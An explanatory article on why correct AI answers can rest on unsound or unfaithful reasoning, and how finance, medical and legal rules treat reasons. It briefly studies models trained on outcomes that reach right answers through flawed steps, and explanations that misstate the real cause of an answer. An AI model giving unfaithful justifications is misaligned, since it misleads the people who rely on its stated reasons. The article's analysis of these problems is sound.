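# Correct answers and sound reasoning: what finance, law and medicine require of AI analysis

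## How can an answer be right when the reasoning is wrong?

An AI system, like a person, can reach a correct conclusion from reasons that are false, incomplete or irrelevant. This is often harmless in daily life, but it can do harm in finance, law and medicine because someone else has to rely on the reasons, such as a risk team defending a valuation, a judge reading a brief, or a doctor deciding whether a suggested diagnosis fits a patient. Most tests of AI systems nevertheless evaluate only the conclusion.

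### How language models produce and receive marks for answers

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't require the model to work out the answer. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, give a puzzle in which Mary will be 10 in three years, John is twice as old as Mary, and the model must find John's age. A model that answers at once may return 20 by associating "twice" with "10". A model that first writes down that Mary is now 7 is more likely to arrive at 14.

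That written working is a chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before or with its answer. Users originally got models to write one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models learn in training to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. Much of that training is trial and error, in which the model attempts many problems and the training procedure makes the kinds of output that earned a reward more likely.

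The reward can depend on the final answer alone, which is called outcome grading, or on the individual steps, which is called process grading. If a model is asked for 15% of 80, it might write that 10% is 8, that 5% is half of that, and that the sum is 12. An outcome grader checks only the 12, while a process grader checks each line. Developers can automate process grading with a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of another model's reasoning. One common rule gives the whole chain the score of its lowest-scoring step. Where no single correct answer exists, as with a legal memo, graders often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that experts usually write. They may leave the marking to a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

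Outcome grading is the most common approach for practical reasons. Xiao and Zhu point out that answer keys are cheap, whereas step-by-step labels are scarce and expensive, and a hard problem has too many valid solutions for anyone to list them all. The drawback is what they call the "right answer for the wrong reason" problem.

### One loan, five properties

An invented case separates properties that people often confuse. A bank asks a system whether a borrower has broken a loan condition that caps debt at three times annual earnings. The borrower owes 400 million and earned 100 million this year. The ratio is four, so the borrower has broken the condition.

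Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which a system's conclusion matches the accepted answer. The answer "broken" counts as correct here, regardless of the reasoning the system gave for it.

Reasoning is sound when its premises are true, each step follows from the earlier ones, and no step the conclusion needs is missing. Suppose the system mistakenly used last year's earnings of 80 million. It would get a ratio of five and reach the same verdict, so its answer would be accurate but its reasoning unsound. A well-presented explanation can still be unsound. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compares two models' explanations of the same question. They match in length, form and confidence but differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer.

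The reasons a system gives a reader are its justification, and faithfulness is the degree to which those stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Imagine that the system prints the correct division, 400 by 100, but that its verdict really came from the word "distressed" in the file's title, and would flip if someone deleted the word. That justification is sound and unfaithful. A system that used the wrong year's earnings and showed as much would be faithful and unsound. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning; one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome of all. Faithfulness is also hard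 to measure. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the verdicts can vary from task to task and model to model. (Some work on AI errors uses the same word for agreement between an output and the user's input, a separate matter, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes.)

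Grounding means that a cited source exists and supports the statement it is cited for. If the system cites clause 7.2 for the cap but that clause deals with dividends, the citation fails even though the arithmetic is correct.

Reliability is correct behaviour that holds across repeated runs, rewordings and unfamiliar cases. The system that uses last year's earnings gives the wrong answer for a borrower with 290 million of debt and otherwise the same figures. The true ratio is 2.9, which is within the limit, but the system divides by last year's 80 million, gets about 3.6 and reports a breach.

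### The same mistake, passed and failed

The choice of test questions alone can determine how long an error stays hidden. An account that starts with 1,000 and pays 10% compound interest a year holds 1,100 after one year and 1,210 after two, because the second year's interest is calculated on 1,100. A system that wrongly uses simple interest adds 100 each year and returns 1,200. This is less than 1% below the correct figure, so a test with a 5% tolerance, such as Xie, Orel and colleagues (2025) use in *FinChain*, marks the answer correct.

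After *n* years the correct balance is 1,000 × 1.1ⁿ, and the faulty method gives 1,000 × (1 + 0.1*n*).

| Years | Compound (correct) | Simple (the error) | Shortfall | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,210 | 1,200 | 0.8% | yes |
| 4 | 1,464 | 1,400 | 4.4% | yes |
| 5 | 1,611 | 1,500 | 6.9% | no |
| 10 | 2,594 | 2,000 | 22.9% | no |

The reasoning is equally wrong in every row. The system would get full marks on a test built from deposits of one to four years, but a bank that then used it for ten-year deposits would understate each balance by nearly a quarter.

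### Ways of being right by unsound reasoning

A small error that falls within a generous tolerance is only one way that flawed reasoning can reach a correct answer. Mathematics has the best catalogue of the others, since readers can check every line. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four annotators review a small model's correct answers to competition-level problems. The model had been trained by outcome grading. They sorted the flaws into six types, and most of the examples below come from their list.

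The most obvious way for wrong reasoning to produce a right answer is luck. Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the answer is 1/2. Lucky answers are easier to get on multiple-choice and true/false questions. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs in which the selection, the reasoning or both were wrong. For one Gemma model on true/false questions, about 96% of these outputs had the right verdict but wrong steps. Occasionally, a model made a small calculation error but still chose the right option because it was close to the model's result.

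Errors can also cancel. A model that computes *x* = −5 instead of 5 still answers correctly if the question asks for the absolute value of *x*. An analyst could similarly understate revenue and costs by the same 10 million and report the right profit.

A model can also get the right answer by using a shortcut that holds in the test data. It may try a rule on *n* = 1, 2 and 3, see that it works and declare it true for every *n*. Sometimes the rule is true, but *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every *n* from 0 to 39 and not for 40, so a test that stopped at 39 would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, if every defaulting borrower in a set of loan files came from one branch, a system could score perfectly by reading the branch name.

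A model can answer correctly from memory, without reasoning, because test questions and their solutions circulate online and end up in training text. Mang and colleagues call passages where a muddled derivation suddenly produces the correct result "Miracle Steps". To find out where these results came from, they made the model answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The gap fits their view that memorisation probably contributes, though a model could also narrow down the candidates from cues in the question.

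Last, the model may skip a step that happens not to matter. In the largest group in the catalogue, 34 of 131 flaws, the model never checked the preconditions of an operation. For example, it divided by *x* without ruling out that *x* is zero. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a model assumed three values of an unknown function without giving grounds and still reached the right answer. A lawyer who forgets to check the time limit for a claim is lucky in the same way if the claim was filed in time.

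Flawed reasoning leads to correct answers often enough that a correct answer is only weak evidence of sound reasoning. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined flawed solutions, meaning those with at least one invalid step, to school-level word problems. The final answer was right in 52% of the flawed solutions where every step was still relevant to the question and followed from the steps before it, and in 24% of the rest. These percentages are imprecise because the sample was small, with about 50 flawed solutions from older mathematical models.

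### Two systems with the same score

The effects of unsound reasoning appear when the cases change. In an example with invented numbers, two systems each answer 90 of 100 test questions correctly. All 90 of system A's correct answers rest on sound reasoning, but only 63 of system B's do. The other 27 came about in one of the ways above. When both systems then face unfamiliar cases, 95% of the soundly reasoned answers stay correct, compared with 40% of the rest. System A is left with about 86 correct answers (90 × 0.95) and system B with about 71 (63 × 0.95 + 27 × 0.40).

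An outcome test rates the two equally, but they end 15 points apart. The whole difference comes from multiplying the 27 unsound answers by the 55-percentage-point gap between the survival rates of sound and unsound answers. If both kinds of answer survived unfamiliar cases at the same rate, the outcome test would have missed nothing that matters in practice for accuracy. So, as far as future accuracy goes, the case for checking the reasoning depends on the size of this gap, which somebody has to measure. There is at least some reason to expect a gap, because Xiao and Zhu describe models that solve a complex problem and then fail when someone rephrases it slightly or adds an irrelevant detail.

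### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Even on familiar cases, an average success rate hides how failures are spread across tasks. One system might succeed every time on 90 tasks and fail every time on 10, while another might succeed nine times in ten on each of the 100. Both average 90%, but users can learn which tasks to avoid giving the first system, whereas the second could fail on any of them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times, calculating its success rate *p* and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. They treat this consistency as one part of reliability, alongside robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether a system's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (limits on the damage when it fails).

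A model's results on the same task can vary widely between attempts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks that involve calling software services. Each model completed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share completed all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models.

Errors also compound over long tasks. If a task has 20 steps, each 95% reliable, and a single failure ruins it, the chance of success is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relationship to estimate how long a task a system can complete. With step accuracy *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). A system therefore has a better than even chance of completing up to 13 steps at 95% accuracy and up to 68 at 99%, so a small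 gain in step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible.

The calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at the next, that the 95% stays constant, and that the system never repairs a mistake. Real systems depart from all three assumptions, and can do better or worse than the calculation predicts. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that it then made more errors, although reasoning models were largely unaffected. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the surplus comes from lenient marking, because the test checks only the end of a chain and the earlier steps that later ones depend on. The rest plausibly reflects correlation, since a model that gets the early part of a workflow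 right tends to get the remainder right too, which concentrates failures in certain chains.

Repairing errors may matter most. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use illustrative numbers to model a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the system has a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing the error, about 60% do. With enough checking, even a very long chain of steps can succeed. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports one on the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. Its steps are small and uniform, and it suits voting on each move. Ordinary agents do much less checking. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent AI systems.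 In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

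## What do financial and medical regulators require besides correct outputs?

Statistical formulas can predict well for bad reasons, so bank supervisors dealt with this problem long before language models existed. They encourage banks to examine a model's method as well as its results. In US medicine, software may avoid regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check its reasoning. Other rules give customers a right to be told the reasons for a decision about them, even if the decision was correct.

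### Two tests of a bank's model

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risk that such models mislead the bank. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. Its most relevant tests here are conceptual soundness, which concerns whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what then happened.

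Suppose a bank builds a model to predict defaults from mortgages it made while house prices were rising. Borrowers in trouble could sell at a profit and repay, so few defaulted, and the model gives little weight to the size of a loan relative to the value of the house. As long as prices keep rising, outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with results, finds nothing wrong. A reviewer of the model's conceptual soundness would ask what happens when prices fall.

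Outcomes analysis can also lack enough data to reveal a bad model. For example, a model might predict that 1% of 500 loans, or about five, will default within a year when the true rate is 2%. The bank investigates only if it sees a number of defaults that would be less than 5% likely if the model were correct, which here means ten or more. At the true rate, there is about a 46% chance that fewer than ten loans default and the bank passes a model that understates the risk by half. This calculation assumes that defaults are independent, which they rarely are in a recession.

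A reviewer can examine the method before any loans go bad. But that review depends on judgement, and an expert may approve an elegant theory that predicts badly, which is a reason to check predictions against outcomes as well. Supervisors also want "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by objective experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be frank and have the standing to get a model changed.

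### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps both tests and effective challenge, but it gives banks considerable freedom in how they assess conceptual soundness. The agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others.

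An interpretability measure, such as a ranking of the inputs that most affect the output, at least concerns how the model works. Benchmarking only compares one model's outputs with another's, so two models that learned the same shortcut from the same data could both pass. The agencies recognise this danger elsewhere in the text, advising banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

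The agencies also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs can still be risky if a bank misapplies it. The mortgage model, for example, might pass both tests but mislead a bank that used it for credit cards. When a bank buys a model, the seller may keep the code and data secret. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's conceptual soundness and to keep comparing its outputs with real outcomes.

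The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions with some autonomy. The agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a conventional machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that, like the system in the earlier example, reads a loan agreement and reports whether the borrower has broken a condition. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for such tools from its general risk management.

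American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, welcomes the removal of a framework that did not fit language models but objects that nothing replaced it. The writer also doubts that the label "guidance" settles much. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and the writer expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI. The agencies acknowledged that more was needed and promised, in the OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future".

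### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for what federal law calls artificial intelligence. The OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers other kinds of AI.

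The OCC's framework creates no enforceable standards, and the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks can still use it to see what an examiner may ask about.

The main principle of the OCC's framework is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows. The OCC includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and suggests classifying them by their consequences, how far the system acts in place of a person and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rules-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework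 for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse or explain a decision.

In the stricter form of human review, called "human in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. The less strict form, "human on the loop", has a person monitor the system with the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The choice can depend on the stakes and the volume of decisions, since nobody can carefully approve thousands of outputs an hour.

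The framework groups testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", which means evidence that the bank's controls keep working. How rigorous and independent the testing should be may depend on how important the use is. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, what data it can reach, which actions it could take and when a person must step in. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The OCC also considers some principles of model risk management instructive here, with adjustments for systems that can give different outputs to the same input or that a supplier keeps updating.

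Most of these controls concern what a system may do and who monitors it. Explainability is one risk factor among several, and the framework does not require a bank to establish why a system gave a particular answer. Supervisors' recent questions have a similar emphasis. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US regulators were asking banks whether they deploy Chinese-developed technology, use agents in cyber defence and can control increasingly autonomous systems. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had prepared their own questions and risk tiers.

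### Reasons for refusing credit

Duties are much firmer when a lender refuses credit. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Citing "internal standards" or saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

A traditional scorecard makes it easy to identify the reasons for a refusal, because it awards points for each factor. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for payment record, 30 for length of credit history and 60 for income, while applicants who only just passed averaged 75, 50 and 65. The shortfalls are 35, 20 and 5, so the lender gives the payment record and the short credit history as its reasons. The official commentary on the regulation accepts this method. A neural network doesn't award points for each factor, so the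 lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, and different estimation methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Regulation B requires faithfulness but not soundness, as those terms were used in the earlier loan example. A lender must disclose the reasons that actually counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, a lender that marked someone down for the age of a car must disclose this even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A lender that gave a more sensible but untrue reason would break the rule. A language model's explanation for rejecting an application therefore does not meet the duty unless the lender can show that it matches the actual reasons for the decision.

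The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the rule to algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender must comply even if its model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot just pick the closest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons if that item is not the real reason. The circulars interpret Regulation B and cannot change it, so the duty to give actual reasons would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circulars.

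On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles a person refused a contract after an automated credit check to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract of about €10 a month after such a check. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Providing the algorithm or a detailed description of every computational step is not enough, because most people could not use either.

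The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell an applicant that she would have passed with a monthly income of €2,000 rather than €1,700. Someone with access to the system can check this by running the system again with the new figure. But the explanation does not show whether the income threshold is reasonable, or which other changes would have had the same effect. If a company claims that the disputed information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in disclosure.

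Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system is used to make a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can require whoever used the system to explain clearly its role and the main elements of the decision. The Act classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Unlike the data protection right, which covers only fully automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when an official or a bank employee made the final decision based on the system's output.

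The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. But the article depends on the high-risk category, and an EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. The new right may therefore have little practical effect before then, but the right in C-203/22 already applies.

### A reasonable basis for investment advice

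The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for each recommendation to a retail customer. The broker must use reasonable diligence to understand the investment's risks, rewards and costs, and must reasonably believe that it is in that particular customer's best interest, given their circumstances. The rule does not judge brokers by results, which would reward or punish them for luck, since sound advice can still lose money.

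The Commission judges this by what the broker knew or should have known at the time, not with hindsight. If a broker recommends a complex bond to a retired customer because an AI system ranked it first, without finding out that the bond could lose most of its value, a later rise in its price does not give the broker a reasonable basis for the recommendation. A good record of past recommendations might count towards a reasonable basis, but it would not by itself show that the broker understood this bond or this customer.

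### Decision support that a clinician can check

US medical law ties reasons to regulation more directly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that helps health professionals to make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency reads the four criteria, all of which a product must meet:

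1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples, or patterns and signals from measuring equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
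4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on them.

If a product fails any of these, it remains a device. Its maker can still sell it, but may first need the FDA's clearance or approval. Congress has in effect let some kinds of software skip the FDA's assessment if the basis for their recommendations can be checked. But a program that looks for tumours in a scan is a device however well it explains its findings, and so is a program that advises patients directly.

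The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, and summarising the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should also include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The agency warns against information overload and wants the details most important to the decision to come first. Developers may use another approach if it lets the professional review the basis for the software's recommendations.

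The FDA may treat one program as a device and exempt another even if their recommendations are equally accurate. Two of its examples are programs that search a database of clinical studies and produce a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, notes the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

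In another example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The developer reported summary results but did not adequately disclose which information from the patient's record the software considered, which variables most influenced a recommendation, or whether the development and validation data were independent. The FDA treats this product as a device too. A doctor cannot judge from a large dataset and an overall performance figure whether the recommendation suits a particular patient.

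The FDA lists AI and machine learning among the methods developers might describe, but it sets no separate test for language models. Language models fit the fourth criterion poorly because a rationale can agree with the guideline it cites and still be unfaithful. The FDA does want doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, which suggests that rationales should be faithful, but it offers no way to measure this. The exemption also assumes that doctors will use the information they receive. A later section covers the evidence on how explanations affect their decisions.

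### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its output. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data can escape device regulation in practice, but if it uses the same data to predict an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is also a device. In urgent cases, assurance therefore has to come mainly from evidence about the product's performance rather than from the user's review.

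The FDA supports this position by citing automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. They may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared, and the agency believes that time pressure makes both more likely. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that the FDA cites only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. That paper is weak evidence for the size of the effect in modern hospitals. But the narrower argument about time does not depend on that paper, because a right to review the basis for a suggestion is of little use to someone who must act at once.

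The current guidance is looser than the 2022 version in other respects. The FDA previously insisted that software offer more than one option. Since 6 January 2026 it has chosen not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails the third criterion, so it relies on the FDA's enforcement policy rather than the statutory exemption. Cooley also notes that the FDA now accepts some risk scores on the same terms.

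The version of 29 January made only a minor correction, deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions, to match the changes of 6 January. The FDA now discusses urgency under the fourth criterion, alongside automation bias. This fits its reasoning that urgent software is a problem because there is too little time to check it.

### AI evidence in drug applications

When a drug company uses AI to produce evidence for the FDA, the agency itself has to rely on the result. In January 2025 it published a draft framework for judging whether an AI model is credible, meaning that there is enough evidence to trust its performance in a particular use. Under the framework, the company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role, assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

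The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay under observation. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the company would need strong evidence. In another example, a model checks whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but the manufacturer also independently tests a sample from each batch before release. A mistake could still be serious, but the model has less influence, so somewhat less evidence may be enough.

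This resembles the two tests of a bank's model. The company has to describe the model's design and training data, explain why it chose them, and measure the model's performance on separate data. But the framework does not require an explanation for each output. A model can be credible even if no one can trace a single prediction from start to finish, as long as the company has documented how it built the model and shown that it works for the stated purpose.

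### The rules compared

| Rule | Accurate outputs? | Checkable reasons? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011) | Yes, through outcomes analysis | Yes, for the model's method | No longer in force; issued as guidance |
| SR 26-2 (2026) | Yes, through outcomes analysis | Yes, for the model's method, with more flexible means | No; excludes generative and agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework (2026) | Testing and monitoring, scaled to the consequences | In part, through documentation and explainability as a risk factor | No; a resource for examiners |
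| Regulation B | No | Yes, the actual and specific reasons for a refusal | Yes |
| EU data protection law, as read in C-203/22 | Not under this right | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not under this article | Yes, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, but tied to high-risk duties that start in December 2027 at the earliest |
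| Regulation Best Interest | No guarantee of results | Yes, a reasonable basis at the time of the recommendation | Yes |
| Exemption for clinical decision support | No prior FDA review; the FDA recommends disclosing validation results | Yes, a basis the clinician can review | The statute is; the FDA's guidance is not |
| FDA framework for AI evidence on drugs (2025 draft) | Yes, for the stated use | For the model's design and data, not for each output | No |

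## When does the law accept a right result reached for wrong reasons?

Most of the rules above tell banks, lenders and software makers what they must be able to explain. Courts often deal with bad reasoning later, after someone has already made a decision. If the result may have been right anyway, US courts will usually set aside a government agency's order, but may uphold a lower court's judgment on appeal.

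### Why agencies and judges get different treatment

The rule for agencies comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. The managers of a utility holding company had bought preferred shares in the company while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganise it. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It found no fraud but believed that earlier court decisions barred managers from trading this way.

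The Supreme Court read the earlier decisions and found no such bar. The Commission's lawyers then defended the order on a different ground, that the agency had learned the dangers of such purchases from its experience with reorganisations. This was a better argument, but the Court would not consider it, because the Commission had not relied on it when it made the order. Courts judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

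The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result but this time based it on its own experience and the statute. Four more years of litigation had changed the reasoning, but the managers still lost when the Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

Appeal courts treat lower courts differently from agencies. In the *Chenery* opinion, Justice Frankfurter restated the settled rule that an appeal court must affirm a correct judgment even if the lower court "gave a wrong reason". He thought it wasteful to send a case back for a judge to reinstate the same decision on a ground the appeal court had already identified.

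Suppose a trial judge dismisses a claim because the claimant missed a two-year deadline. The judge has looked at the wrong statute, and the right one allows three years, but the claimant waited four. An appeal court can uphold the dismissal because it can apply the right statute itself, and the claim still fails. It has less freedom when the law leaves the decision to an agency's judgment. Suppose an agency may fine a company up to $100,000 depending on how serious its conduct was, and it chooses $50,000 partly because it misread the law. The court cannot look up the fine the agency would have chosen had it read the law correctly. Congress gave that choice to the agency, and a court that supplied a new reason for the $50,000 would be making the choice itself. Justice Frankfurter compared this to a jury trial, where appeal judges cannot find a fact themselves if the outcome depends on it and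 the jury never found it.

The Supreme Court applied the rule to banking in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had barred a bank's former chief executive from the industry and fined him $125,000. An appeals court found that the agency had made legal errors about whether his conduct caused the bank's losses, but upheld the penalties because enough evidence supported them. The Supreme Court reversed because the agency had discretion over the penalties and so had to reconsider them under the correct law.

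Both rules have limits. A court need not send an order back to an agency if the law required that order whatever the agency thought. An appeal court can affirm on a new ground only if the trial record supports it, which it may not if nobody presented evidence on the point. The law's treatment of wrong reasons therefore depends on whether someone else can work out the correct result without them, and not simply on whether an agency or a judge made the decision. A wrong reason may do no harm when the result can be checked this way, as with the missed deadline, but when the result was a matter of judgement, a reviewer has no correct answer to compare it with and can assess only the reasons.

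### When the stated reason is not the real one

Courts reviewing an agency's decision normally assume its stated reasons are the real ones. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a rare exception. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

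The Supreme Court held that Ross had the power to add the question and had weighed the evidence reasonably, but it still ruled against him. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department did so only after he contacted the Attorney General. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the voting-rights reason seemed contrived. He wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court sent the decision back, and the administration dropped the question.

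In the terms used earlier, the justification could be sound and still fail because it was unfaithful. But courts rarely go this far. Officials are allowed to have unstated motives as well as the stated one, and a challenger must ordinarily make a strong showing of bad faith before investigating an official's thinking. The stated reason here was plausible, and the judges recognized it as a pretext from the emails and the order of events. If an official decided first and then had a language model write the reasons, the polished text would not reveal this. The comparable evidence would be the instructions to the model and the times of the drafts.

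### How judges assess an expert's method

Judges also decide whether a jury may hear an expert, usually without being able to tell whether the expert's conclusion is right. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families claimed that an anti-nausea drug taken in pregnancy had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of published patient data. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the methods.

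The Supreme Court replaced general acceptance with a broader test of reliability. A judge may ask whether the theory can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the technique is wrong, what standards control its use, and whether scientists accept it. The judge should focus "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate". The judge must therefore exclude expert testimony based on an unreliable method, even if its conclusion is right. But because the judge may consider the error rate, a record of correct results can be evidence that a method is reliable.

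Four years later, *General Electric v. Joiner* made the line between method and conclusion less strict. Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he repaired. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses, but Joiner was an adult human with far smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. They also cited four studies of people, none of which supported their conclusion.

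Joiner's experts relied on animal studies and studies of workers, both respectable methods, but did not establish the step from those studies to their conclusions. The Court held that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. An expert's own assurance is not enough to fill that gap.

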